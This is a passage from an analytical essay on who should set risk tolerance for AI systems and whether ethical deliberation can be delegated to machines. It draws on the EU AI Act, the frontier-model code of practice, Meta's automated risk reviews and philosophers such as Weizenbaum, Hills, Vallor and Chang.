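| Which kinds of use count as high-risk | The European Commission, which sets and updates the categories |
| Whether a listed system is harmless enough to be exempt | The provider |
| What the technical standards require | Private standards bodies, at the Commission's request |
| Which errors matter most, and how much residual risk is acceptable | Mostly the provider, within any standards |
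| Whether to use a system despite its residual risk | The organisation that deploys it |
| When a risk is bad enough to correct or withdraw a system | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for general-purpose models |

The table leaves out courts and legislatures because they mostly act before or after these decisions. It also leaves out the people a system affects. Orwat and colleagues point out that the Act gives these people no explicit right to be consulted, and warn that a deployer may ignore or misunderstand the provider's disclosures and so pass a risk on to the public without deciding to.

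### Release decisions on frontier models

The same pattern appears when companies decide whether to release frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The EU's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, describes the decision in detail. Signing is voluntary, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, following the code does not conclusively prove that a company has complied with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the safety chapter may still shape what people expect of developers worldwide.

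The text in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* requires a company that signs it to identify the large-scale risks its model poses and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The company must then compare each risk with acceptance criteria that it has written and justified itself. These are normally *tiers*, measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company must add a safety margin in case its tests are wrong or its safeguards fail. If a risk is unacceptable, the company may not proceed until it has added protections and assessed the model again.

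Suppose a company tests a new model on 100 cyberattack tasks. It decided beforehand that a model which completes 60 or more is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. The new model completes 54. After earlier releases, users found better ways of prompting the models, which then completed up to eight more tasks than the company had measured. If the company adds a margin of eight to allow for this, the score becomes 62 and it must hold the model back, but if it adds only five, which might be the average increase, the score is 59 and it can go ahead with the release.

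An AI system could run the 100 tasks and estimate how far the test underestimates the model's ability. Neither result would show whether the company's margin should cover the average underestimate or the worst one, and the code requires only that the margin be "appropriate".

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* welcomes the tiers because they require companies to decide in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable, rather than use their discretion just before a launch. This does constrain a company that has spent heavily on a model and wants to sell it, but the code lets signatories update their criteria as long as they record what changed and why.

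Outside checks therefore matter. A signatory must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its criteria within five business days of confirming them, and report on each model before putting it on the EU market. It must also give independent evaluators access after release, unless the model is similar to or safer than one already assessed. The company still chooses its own criteria, but these measures expose them to criticism. The United States has relied more on persuasion. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Meta as the last major American developer holding out against federal review of its AI. This is a weaker check than the EU's because a company can refuse review for months, while a signatory must report before its model goes on the market.

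### Whether companies should set risk levels for the public

Orwat and colleagues object that companies have no legitimate authority to decide how far AI may restrict people's rights. A court asks whether such a restriction serves the public interest, whether it is necessary and whether something less intrusive would work, while a company weighs it against its own profits. A company is also likely to reduce a risk only to the level it has called acceptable, without asking whether it should use the system at all. Because companies differ in how much risk they accept, people with the same rights receive different levels of protection. The researchers think handing the choice to standards bodies would not help much, because these bodies neither represent society nor have experience interpreting rights.

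The usual defence of letting companies set risk tolerance is that they know their products. Orwat and colleagues accept that private providers hold most of the knowledge about what harm AI causes, but see this as a problem because outsiders cannot check it. NIST adds that the right tolerance depends heavily on the particular use. Another argument is that there are too many decisions for any parliament to debate. Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, reports that Meta, where he is chief compliance and privacy officer for products, conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year.

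These are good reasons to let companies estimate risks and apply limits, but weaker reasons to let them choose the limits. A legislature can set a general limit and leave others to apply it to individual cases, as Britain's safety regulator does for workplace deaths. For example, a law on benefit checks might allow an agency to delay at most five honest claimants for each fraudulent claim it stops. The scoring tool would meet that limit at the high cut-off, where it delays four, but not at the lower one, where it delays about six. The rule is crude, but voters could understand it and change it.

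Orwat and colleagues would object to some rules of this kind, because they argue that accepting a risk to the fundamental rights of a certain percentage of people means treating those people as less than equal in worth. Applied strictly, this argument would rule out any procedure that makes mistakes, including checks by caseworkers. It is more convincing when mistakes repeatedly harm the same people, as they might with claimants who have irregular earnings.

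### What AI does in risk work

AI systems already do much of the work that comes before a decision about risk. Protti describes a system that fills in review documents, finds the legal requirements that apply to a product, scans proposals for problems while engineers are still writing the code, and tracks changes to hundreds of data protection laws. Little of this work determines how much risk is acceptable, and a person can check most of it.

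Finding hazards is probably the safest of these tasks to give to an AI system, because a false suggestion wastes a few minutes of a reader's time, while a missed hazard may do much more harm. If someone at the benefits office asked an LLM what could go wrong with the scoring tool, and it mentioned evictions, the office could start recording them. But staff may wrongly treat the list as complete. A fair test would be to give the system the plans of an old project and check whether it lists the harms that later occurred, but a system trained on news reports about the project might repeat them from those reports.

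Monitoring involves more judgement than it seems to. Suppose the office has an AI system read every complaint and alert a manager when a certain number mention rent arrears. Whoever sets that number at three or at 30 is deciding how much hardship justifies interrupting her, and is therefore setting part of the office's risk tolerance.

Probability estimates are harder to check than documents or lists, and more persuasive. Orwat and colleagues note that numbers can have an "aura of objective truth" even when they rest on value judgements, and NIST observes that people often perceive AI systems as more objective than humans.

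One test is *calibration*. A tool is well calibrated if 20% of the claims it gives a 20% chance of fraud turn out to be fraudulent, and the same holds for its other estimates. But since 2% of the office's claims are fraudulent, a tool that gave every claim a 2% chance would be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for telling fraudulent claims from legitimate ones.

The *Brier score* also rewards a forecaster for telling cases apart. It is the average of the squared difference between each estimate and what happened, counting fraud as 1 and honesty as 0, so a perfect forecaster scores 0. The tool that always answers 2% scores 0.0196. A second tool that gives a 20% chance to the 500 claims above the high cut-off and about 1% to the rest, which matches the supplier's results, scores 0.0179. The scores are close and both look excellent, but only the second tool could help the office choose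 which claims to check, and it could help stop 100 fraudulent claims a month. When the harm is rare, a supplier can therefore quote an impressive accuracy figure for a tool that cannot tell one claim from another. An office should ask how much better the tool does than a forecast that always gives the average rate.

Even a long record gives little evidence about the chance of a very rare disaster. Suppose one AI system puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000 for each product, and another puts it at 1 in 10,000. A company then watches 100 products for ten years without a disaster. The chance of this is 90% if the second system is right and 37% if the first is. The record therefore favours the lower estimate by only about two and a half to one, although the estimates differ by a factor of ten, as do Britain's upper risk limits for workers and the public.

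A company in this position may compare the system's estimates with those of an expert panel instead. Close agreement shows that the system can reproduce expert opinion cheaply. It is weaker evidence that the estimates are right, because the system has probably learned from the same publications as the experts and will tend to make the same mistakes. Disagreement may be more valuable if the system can explain its estimates, since the experts can then check whether they overlooked something.

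The code of practice requires the safety margin to take account of how accurate similar assessments have been. A company that relies on an untested AI estimate should therefore leave a wider margin than one whose estimates have a good record, and could narrow it as evidence of accuracy accumulates.

### Automated risk review at Meta

Meta has gone further in automating risk decisions than most companies are known to have gone. Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* that internal documents described a plan to automate up to 90% of the company's risk assessments. Previously, human reviewers assessed nearly every change to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for risks to privacy, children and public information, and product teams could not launch a change to billions of users without the reviewers' approval.

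Under the new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an "instant decision", which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then verifies that it has met the requirements and launches. People still review some projects, such as those that involve new risks or those for which the team requests a review, but human review is no longer the default.

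Meta told Allyn and Bond that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle novel and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. The documents showed that Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, called the report a mischaracterisation. In *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, he said that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He said that people decide in advance what a product must do, such as when it must delete users' data, and that the system applies those rules and refers anything they do not cover to a person. But he confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decisions, and said the process would at first cover privacy, AI governance,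 youth protection, and safety and security.

Sherman's account and the critics' are more compatible than they sound. If people write the rules, they choose the criterion. But if the system then decides what the rules require of a product, and nobody looks at that product again before launch, Meta has delegated the application of that criterion. This is unlikely to worry anyone when the rule is to delete data after 90 days, but if a rule covers features that might harm teenagers, most of the judgement may lie in applying it.

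Someone must also decide which changes are low-risk, which is itself a risk assessment. A small change to how teenagers receive messages might look routine on a form but help people who prey on them. The system also depends on what the product team writes on the form. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told Allyn and Bond that most engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to become so. Meta judges product teams partly by how quickly they launch products. Krieger had seen earlier self-assessments become "box-checking exercises", which suggests that these incentives could weaken the process whether a person or a machine reads the form.

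Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) went further in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, written for the privacy group EPIC. They argued that AI is unsuited to the task and that Meta was putting profit ahead of safety. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, was more favourable. She told Allyn and Bond that a company that wants both speed and quality needs more AI, because people can only do so much, but that people must check the systems.

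In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, saying that technology could now handle routine processes (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*). *Meta layoffs* (The Week, 2025) reported that more than 100 jobs were cut, and that AI would review low-risk updates, with people auditing them later, while people would still review high or novel risks.

An audit after launch can measure how often the system is wrong, but it leaves most of the errors in place. Suppose Meta conducts 20,000 reviews a year and automates 18,000 of them, and the system misses a serious risk in one of every 200 automated reviews, or 90 a year. If auditors recheck 5% of the automated decisions, they can expect to find four or five of the missed risks, after the products have reached users. The other 85 or so remain until somebody complains, unless the auditors recognise a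 pattern and look for similar cases.

By March 2026, Protti was saying that AI did a "first pass" in most cases and experts double-checked its accuracy. This is decision support if the experts check before launch and think the matter through, but it is still delegation if they check a sample afterwards, and Protti does not specify which he means. He also claims "dramatically better outcomes" without giving an error rate for the new process or the old one. Meta could settle much of the dispute by having people and the system review the same few hundred products separately, then publishing what each missed. The old reviewers' record would matter as much as the system's, since one former employee told Allyn and Bond that outsiders who scrutinized new products regularly found problems Meta should have taken more seriously.

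In December 2026, AFP's *EU says Meta failing to protect Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads* (2026) reported that the EU had accused Meta of failing to protect users from fraudulent advertisements. According to ČT24's *Meta podle Bruselu nebrání uživatele před podvodnými reklamami*, the European Commission's preliminary view is that Meta did not properly assess how likely or severe the risk was, and paid too little attention to tactics scammers use repeatedly, such as AI-generated advertisements that imitate public figures. Meta can still respond. If the Commission confirms the finding, it can fine the company up to 6% of its yearly worldwide turnover, which would be more than $12 billion on last year's figures.

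This case is an example of an outside check. Meta assessed the risk, and the Commission, which has the power to punish it, is now disputing the assessment. The case is not a verdict on Meta's automated reviews, because the Commission has not linked the two and, according to Meta's documents from 2025, decisions about EU products and users stayed with its headquarters in Ireland.

### Whether an AI system could supply the tolerance itself

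An organisation that struggles to choose a tolerance might ask an LLM what it would do. The answer would reveal a *risk attitude*, which is how much expected benefit someone will give up to avoid uncertainty. Suppose the benefits office can choose between a measure that is sure to save 90,000 euros and one with an even chance of saving 200,000 euros or nothing. The gamble saves 100,000 euros on average, so an adviser who recommends the sure 90,000 is giving up 10,000 euros in expected savings for certainty, and is to that extent *risk-averse*. The office could measure the adviser's attitude quite precisely by varying the sure amount until the recommendation changes.

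A single measurement of an LLM's attitude to risk would mean little, because the result might depend on how the question was worded. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1981 that wording affects people's choices. They described a disease that would kill 600 people and offered two programmes. When the choice was between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, 72% chose the certain option. When the same choice was described as 400 certain deaths or a two-in-three chance that all 600 would die, 78% chose the gamble. An LLM trained on human writing might have learned the same habit. The insurance experiments, in which a "not" could reverse a model's conclusion about a policy, are another reason to check whether wording affects an LLM's choices.

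The office should also vary the role it gives the system. An LLM might recommend the sure 90,000 euros when told to act as a cautious auditor, and the gamble when told to act as an ambitious manager. The LLM would be following instructions correctly, but whoever wrote them would have set the tolerance, perhaps without noticing. Different models could also give different answers, as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did about breaking contracts. The office's tolerance might then change when it switched supplier or its supplier updated the model, without anyone deciding to change it.

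Suppose a system passed all these tests and treated a three-week delay as costing 78 euros in every wording and role. The office could then predict what the system would do, but it would still have no reason to think 78 euros was the right figure for its claimants. The figure would have come from the training texts and the developer's later adjustments, and neither the developer nor the people who wrote those texts were considering housing support in this city.

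Human attitudes to risk also have accidental causes. A manager may be cautious because her parents once lost their savings, and being human does not make her caution better justified than the system's. A public body should therefore not let her temperament set its policy either. She can decide for the office because someone appointed her to do so and others can question and overrule her figure. The system's figure can gain the same standing if someone with that authority adopts it.

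To endorse the figure meaningfully, the managers would need to see that, at 78 euros, they would have almost no reason to prefer the high cut-off to the lower one. They might decide that 78 euros undervalued the delay and choose 200 euros instead, or they might accept it and publish it so that claimants could object. Either way, the system could then apply the figure to thousands of claims without their further approval, until a new version of the model produced a different value for a delay.

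## Whether ethical deliberation can be handed to a machine

Once the benefits office has decided how much harm a delay does, it still has to decide whether it may use people's earnings and addresses to choose whose payments to delay. Suppose it finds that the link with fraud is real. Among the 2,000 claimants who moved recently, 4% are committing fraud, compared with 1.5% of the other 8,000. At the high cut-off, the tool flags 250 people from each group, 50 of whom are committing fraud. A flag is therefore equally accurate for both groups. But about 10% of the honest movers must wait three weeks for their money, compared with about 2.5% of the other honest claimants.

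Two managers could accept all these figures and still disagree about whether the office is fair. One thinks it is fair if it checks equal risks equally. The other thinks it is unfair to make a woman who moved to escape a violent husband wait because other people who moved have lied. Settling this takes *ethical deliberation*, which means identifying the moral considerations in a case, weighing them and reaching a conclusion one can justify to others.

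### The steps of ethical deliberation

The managers first have to notice what matters. The supplier's test measured only how much fraud the tool caught and how many honest people it delayed, so a manager who read it would not have learned that honest movers wait four times as often as other honest claimants. An LLM might have raised the question of whether some honest claimants are delayed more often than others. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, hope that AI can correct ignorance, confusion and bias in moral judgement, and use the allocation of donated kidneys as their test case. But Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, find it plausible that robots will lack capacities that people need for moral decisions, such as empathy. That lack is less of a problem at this step, because a manager can judge whether a consideration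 suggested by an LLM is relevant without knowing whether the LLM felt anything, though it is harder for her to judge what the LLM has left out.

The managers should then hear from the people affected. An AI system could interview all 2,000 movers, and would probably find objections that a public meeting of 20 people would miss. But a summary such as "most respondents were concerned about delays" would leave out the woman and her husband. Claimants may also reasonably want to speak to someone who can change the policy.

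After that, the managers weigh the fraud the tool would stop against the unfairness to honest movers, and choose a policy. Weighing and choosing are separate steps, because weighing does not always show which policy is better. Finally, the managers must stand by the choice, which means giving their reasons to the people it disadvantages and reconsidering if those people have a good objection.

Most philosophers who object to delegation would let a machine help with noticing. They disagree about which later steps people must keep, and why.

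### Weizenbaum's objection to capable machines

In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. He was alarmed that people confided in it and that some of his colleagues wanted to develop automated therapy. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that some tasks should not be given to computers. According to Just Tech's summary of the book, he distinguished *deciding*, which a programmer can reduce to calculation, from *choosing*, which takes judgement and draws on things like emotion.

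The computer scientist John McCarthy asked in a review what could be wrong with computer therapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, replied that lobotomy also "cures" some disorders, at a price. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In some dealings, such as therapy, nobody should lead a person to see himself as a mere object.
2. Handing such dealings to a computer leads people to see themselves that way, however well the computer performs.
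3. The damage this does to human culture outweighs the benefits.
4. Therefore, nobody should hand these dealings to computers, even capable ones.

Weizenbaum wrote that he saw no way to put a bound on machine intelligence, although he thought it would always be alien to some human concerns because a computer does not grow up among people as a child does. But his book also contains an argument about ability. The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* quotes his advice that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom", because nobody knows how to make them wise. The word "now" makes this advice provisional, so someone who accepts it could change her mind when computers improve, though the argument about self-image would still apply.

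The second premise is the weak point. It predicts how people will react, but Weizenbaum called it his "fear" and offered no study of patients to support it. People can also make each other feel like objects. His own example was surgeons who, after years of cutting and sewing patients, come to see everyone as objects, and a caseworker with ninety files may come to see claimants the same way. If claimants felt better understood by a machine than by a hurried official, his premise would support using the machine. He also told McCarthy that he could not see how computer therapy could "cure" anyone in a sufficiently broad sense of the word. This risks making his conclusion true by definition, since no result for patients could then count against it.

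His argument applies better to a claimant's interview than to the managers' meeting about policy. It may also count against the policy itself. If the office delays a woman because of what other movers have done, it treats her as an instance of a type, even if a caseworker applies the rule by hand.

A ban on giving computers any task with moral content would also be hard to maintain. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that a machine that is both generally intelligent and good has to make its own moral judgements. Even an assistant that only drafts an office's letters must judge how bluntly to tell someone that her rent money will be late.

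### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser objected to autonomous weapons in 2015 on the ground that a machine can't act for moral reasons. They imagine a racist soldier who breaks no rule of war and kills only legitimate targets, but does it because he hates them. Most of us think something is wrong with what he does. We would also be uneasy about an army that deliberately recruited sociopaths, even obedient ones who never shot the wrong person. The philosophers think that autonomous weapons share the sociopath's defect:

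1. When someone makes a grave moral decision, it matters morally that she acts for the reasons that make the action right.
2. Acting for a reason requires an attitude towards it, such as believing that it counts in favour of the action.
3. AI systems have no such attitudes.
4. Therefore, there is always something morally wrong with letting an AI system make a grave moral decision, even if it picks the right option.

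They thought the objection always counts against armies using these weapons, but that other considerations can outweigh it, for instance if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

They also argued that nobody can write morality down as a complete set of rules, so a machine that follows rules will sometimes misjudge. This argument is about a machine's ability to judge correctly, and it has less force against LLMs, which learn from examples rather than relying on a programmer's list of moral rules. The argument about reasons doesn't depend on how often the machine is right.

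A defender of the scoring tool could answer that the office acts, and the tool is only its instrument. This answer works for applying a policy, but not for choosing one. Nobody objects that a thermostat heats a hospital ward without caring about the patients. Similarly, if the managers have thought about fairness and adopted a policy for good reasons, the office acts for those reasons each time it uses the tool to apply the policy. But if the managers ask an LLM whether group-based suspicion is fair and adopt its verdict without considering the reasons for it, nobody in the office has acted on the reasons that make the policy right, and neither has the LLM if the third premise is true.

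Motives may also matter little to the people a decision affects. Kant compared a shopkeeper who gives correct change out of duty with one who does it to keep his customers. We admire the first more, but customers of both get the money they are due. Similarly, a claimant whose housing support arrives on time has received what the office owed her, and she might well prefer a reliable machine to a well-meaning official who makes more mistakes.

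### Moral deference and moral understanding

*Moral deference* means adopting a moral conclusion because one trusts the source, without grasping the reasons for it. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) surveys a debate about why this seems odd. Most people would believe a friend who told them that fish feel pain, but would hesitate to stop eating fish just because she said it was wrong.

Hills's own explanation is that deference fails to give a person *moral understanding*, which she defines as a set of abilities. Let *p* be the conclusion that the office should not delay movers more than others, and *q* the reason that honest movers would pay for other people's fraud. A manager who understands why *p* is true can:

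- follow someone else's explanation of it, and give one in her own words;
- draw the conclusion *p* from the reason *q*, and give *q* as the reason when someone tells her *p*;
- do both of these in similar cases, with a different conclusion and a different reason.

A manager who has merely accepted an LLM's verdict would fail on the last item. If the supplier next proposes to flag everyone who lives on a street with several past frauds, she won't know whether the same objection applies and will have to ask the LLM again.

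Hills's argument against deference is this:

1. A morally worthy action is a right action done for the right reasons.
2. Someone who acts on a bare verdict has not grasped the reasons that make the action right.
3. Her action may therefore be right, but it is not morally worthy.
4. Therefore, moral deference falls short of the ideal, and people who can develop their own understanding should normally do so.

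Hills draws a modest conclusion. A temperate person would drink one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop at one may do better not to drink at all. Similarly, people with poor moral judgement may do better to follow advice. Hills cites Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it in less obvious cases. Jones thinks Peter should believe the women who tell him that a man is behaving in a sexist way, even when he cannot see why.

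*Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) grants that trusting someone's word yields knowledge without understanding, but denies that this makes the trust bad, or that people would understand more if they ignored reliable testimony. A manager who defers may know that a policy is unfair without fully seeing why, and refusing the advice could leave the manager with neither the knowledge nor the understanding.

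Hills is also mostly concerned with the character of the person who decides, whereas a public office exists to serve other people. If an official insists on working everything out for herself and gets it wrong, claimants suffer for the sake of her moral education. This seems the best reply to Hills for public decisions, though it assumes that the source is more reliable than the official.

The problem is also much smaller if the source gives reasons. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can pass on understanding when the speaker and listener cooperate and the listener does not simply defer. A manager could ask an LLM for the best case on each side, question it, and try out her conclusion on new examples. She would then be using it for decision support. But reading a good explanation is not enough, because Hills defines understanding by what a person can do.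 A colleague could test the manager by asking her about the street with several past frauds before she signs anything.

Robert Howell worries that someone who accepts a moral conclusion on trust may know that it is true but not care about it, or not connect it with her other beliefs. A manager who took it on trust that the office should not use address histories might not notice, or mind, if the supplier added postcodes that carry much of the same information. Hills replies that people can be just as indifferent to conclusions they reached by intuition, and that trusting a good source may be a first step towards caring.

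### Losing moral skill

Green, in *Artificial Intelligence Decision Making and Moral Deskilling*, defines moral deskilling as losing the skill of making moral decisions through lack of practice. The idea comes from Vallor (2015), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, who adapted it from research on what happened to machinists and artisans when factories automated their work. Her argument concerns what many acts of delegation do over time:

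1. People develop moral skills by practising them.
2. When machines make moral decisions, people practise less.
3. Practical wisdom and good character depend on those skills.
4. Therefore, widespread delegation threatens people's wisdom and character unless they find other ways to practise.

Managers at the benefits office whose judgement has weakened will also be worse at noticing when the AI system is wrong, so they would find the loss hard to detect.

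Vallor thinks the same technology could instead teach people new moral skills or improve existing ones, but that markets and culture do not currently encourage this. *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* (2017) adds a reason to doubt that the problem will correct itself. Automation has historically created new kinds of skilled work eventually, but present technical, political and economic conditions may break that pattern.

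The second and third premises are plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown. The *TWCF Project Description* from Humanising Machine Intelligence, a research group at the Australian National University, treats whether automating moral decisions weakens moral skill as an open question. The comparison with machinists may also mislead, because people get moral practice at home as well as at work. A caseworker who stops deciding which claims to check still has to be fair to her children and honest with her colleagues. But that practice may not teach her to spot unfairness in a table of flag rates.

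In *Tools of war and virtue*, Hovd (2023) argues against Vallor that technology is less likely to stop individuals from developing moral traits than to change what their institutions can do. Suppose the office used to hold a monthly meeting where caseworkers argued about doubtful claims, and cancelled it when the tool arrived. Every caseworker might still have a good conscience, but they would no longer have an occasion to point out that something was unfair and have the office act on it.

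Neither version supports a ban on delegation. If skill depends on practice, the office could preserve some by keeping the monthly meeting and having caseworkers judge 20 of the 500 flagged claims before they see the tool's score. This would take a little time, but the office would learn whether its staff were getting worse at judging claims.

### Ruth Chang on hard choices

In *Human in the Loop!*, the philosopher Ruth Chang makes an argument that would apply even to a perfectly informed machine. It begins with the claim that options can compare in a fourth way, in addition to the three we usually assume: better, worse, or equally good. Two options are *on a par* when they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. Typically, each is better in some respects and the two are similar in overall value. Her examples include choosing between medicine and architecture as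 a career.

The benefits office might face such a choice if the supplier could remove earnings and address data from the tool. With the same 500 checks, the reduced tool would stop 70 fraudulent claims instead of 100 and delay 430 honest claimants instead of 400, but honest claimants who had moved house would be no more likely to wait than anyone else. After long discussion, the managers think that neither version is better. The two do not seem exactly equal either, because any small improvement to the reduced tool would then make it better, and the managers would probably still find the choice hard if it stopped 72 fraudulent claims instead of 70. They can still compare the two, since a reduced tool that stopped only one fraudulent claim would plainly be worse.

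Chang's argument continues from there:

1. When two options are on a par, the reasons for and against them do not determine which to choose.
2. A calculation can only process those reasons, so it can't settle the matter.
3. A person can settle it by committing to one option, which gives her a reason to choose it that she did not have before.
4. A machine cannot make that commitment for her.
5. Therefore, people must make hard choices themselves.

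Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* gives the example of a woman who could make a life with Tom, Dick or Harry. By committing to Harry, she makes him the best partner for her. He was not the best beforehand, so even a flawless matchmaking program could not have identified him as the best.

The second premise explains why ordinary software misses hard choices. Say a system scores the full tool 9 out of 10 for stopping fraud and 4 for sharing delays evenly, and the reduced tool 6 and 8. If the weight on stopping fraud is *w* and the weight on sharing delays is 1 − *w*, the totals are:

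- full tool: 9*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4 + 5*w*
- reduced tool: 6*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 2*w*

The full tool wins if *w* is above 4/7 (about 57%), the reduced tool wins if it is below, and they tie at exactly 4/7. Whatever the weight, the system is designed to report only better, worse or equal. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, calls this the identification problem. He argues that agents designed to optimise several objectives cannot recognise options that lack a common measure, and could not resolve such a choice even if they did. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) point to another difficulty, that parity does not carry over from one comparison to the next. A design job may be on a par with a law job, and also with the same law job at a slightly higher salary, but the two law jobs are not on a par, because one pays more. A system that ranks its options in a single list will get this wrong.

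LLMs do not score options in this way when they answer a question, and an LLM could easily write that the managers face a hard choice. Testing would have to show whether it would write this about the right cases.

### Picking by rule or by lot

An obvious reply to Chang is that a machine does not need to commit. It could follow a rule, such as "when options are on a par, choose the one that treats people more equally", or pick at random. If the reasons favour neither option, choosing either one cannot be a mistake.

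Chang thinks that nothing about the options rules out flipping a coin when we are uncertain which is better, when they cannot be compared at all, or when a vague concept leaves the answer open. But in a hard choice, she says, the way the options compare never permits a coin flip.

That seems too strict, and it fits awkwardly with Chang's own account, in which people facing hard choices either commit or *drift*. Someone may drift into living with Harry, choosing it intentionally without putting herself behind it. If drifting is sometimes permissible, it is unclear why flipping a coin is not, since the person who drifts has no more reason for her choice than the coin provides. Hard choices are also difficult to tell apart from uncertain ones in practice. The two tools the managers hesitate over may be on a par, or one may be better and the managers have not worked out which. On Chang's view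 the coin is permissible in only one of these cases, but they feel the same to the person deciding.

Drawing lots still has a serious defect for a public body. Suppose the office flips a coin and keeps the full tool. When the woman who escaped her husband asks why she must wait, the office can truthfully say only that the coin came down heads. Lots are a fair way to share a burden among people whose cases are equally strong, for example if the office wanted to check 50 random claims a month, but they are a poor way to choose the policy itself because they leave the office with no reason to give the people who lose.

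A rule works better because people can commit to it. If the managers decide in advance, publicly and on behalf of the office, to favour equal treatment whenever the options are on a par, a machine can apply their decision to a thousand cases. Chang's argument therefore allows more delegation than it first appears to. However, people must adopt the rule knowing what they are choosing, so a supplier's default setting would not be enough.

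It also requires the machine to recognise when the rule applies, and Chang wants engineers to work on this. She thinks machines that decide for people are already here and will spread, so she would not confine AI to giving advice, but she wants it to identify hard choices and pass them to people. Her project to design such systems has a research grant backed by the British government, according to *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law. Goodman (2021) is less hopeful, and argues in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* that parity shows AI can't help with some choices. Wang doubts that passing choices to people will be enough, since in many settings nobody is available to make them.

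### Artificial moral advisers

The most developed proposal for using AI in ethics avoids many of these objections by starting from the user's own values. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) describe software that would gather facts and report which option best meets moral criteria the user supplies. Someone who cares about animals could ask it for a restaurant that serves no factory-farmed meat. It would find one faster than she could, without being influenced by a nice sign outside.

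They model their adviser on the *ideal observer* of the American philosopher Roderick Firth, an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact and is impartial, unemotional and consistent. Firth's observer judges what is right for everyone, whereas their adviser applies the user's own principles, so its output "you ought to do *x*" means "if these are your principles, you ought to do *x*". If users cannot state their principles, the software could infer them from answers to questions about example cases.

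The case for such an adviser is that people often fail to meet their own standards. Giubilini and Savulescu mention that outbreaks of plague in India and Zaire in the 1990s led to military quarantines, while HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which kill more people, did not. An adviser might find a similar inconsistency at the benefits office. If the managers refuse to base checks on nationality because that would punish people for what others did, the adviser could prompt them to explain why they accept checks based on address histories.

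The managers would not have to agree. Giubilini and Savulescu expect some of the advice to be unwelcome and regard this as useful. For example, the machine might advise a user who wants to do the most good to give away half her income. She might decide to give a third, or decide that her principle was too demanding. Philosophers call this process of adjusting principles and particular judgements until they fit together *reflective equilibrium*. It is hard to object to this use of a machine on Hills's or Vallor's grounds, because the user has to think more than she would have alone.

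Other uses they suggest are closer to deference. They imagine a Catholic version of the adviser for people who want to be good Catholics but do not know which principles apply. They also want a panel of moral experts to install basic filters, so that the software would not advise a psychopath on how to kill. Filters against killing and stealing are easy to accept. But if the experts added one against singling out groups, they would be deciding the benefits office's question before the managers asked it. If they left it out, they would be treating the practice as one on which decent people may differ.

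In a related experiment, *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 people to train an AI agent to decide for them whether doctors should try to restart their hearts, in five imagined stages of illness. The participants agreed with 86.7% of the agent's decisions. Earlier research cited in the paper found that relatives who make such decisions misjudge the patient's wishes in about a third of cases. The figures are not directly comparable, because the participants were healthy enough to train and correct the agent. Still, an accurate prediction is very useful when the right answer is whatever the patient would want. On Chang's argument, however, there is no wish for the agent to predict if living a few more weeks and dying sooner are on a par for someone who never committed to either.

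### Trusting a moral source as we trust a doctor

We don't think less of patients for taking medicines without understanding how they work. The philosopher Julia Markovits, whose view Hills reports, argues that a patient who takes a drug because her doctor recommends it has a good reason to take it, and that acting on moral testimony can be just as worthy. Paulina Sliwa, whom Hills also discusses, thinks nothing is wrong with moral deference as such. She thinks cases of it seem odd for other reasons, because the person may be shockingly ignorant, as when someone has to ask whether killing the innocent is wrong, or may be trying to avoid responsibility.

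The comparison with doctors fits some kinds of medical advice better than others. When a doctor says that one drug works better than another, they are reporting a fact that serves a goal the patient already has. But a doctor who says that a patient ought to accept six months of pain for an extra year of life is choosing the goal, and many patients would want to make that choice themselves.

The doctor's reliability is also easier to establish, because she has a licence and others can see whether her patients recover. The office can likewise check fraud predictions by waiting to see which claims turn out to be fraudulent, but no later event will show whether it was fair to delay the movers. If the managers test an AI system by how often it agrees with them, they will choose one that shares their mistakes. To test it against the judgement of moral experts, they would first have to identify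 the experts without any accreditation to rely on.

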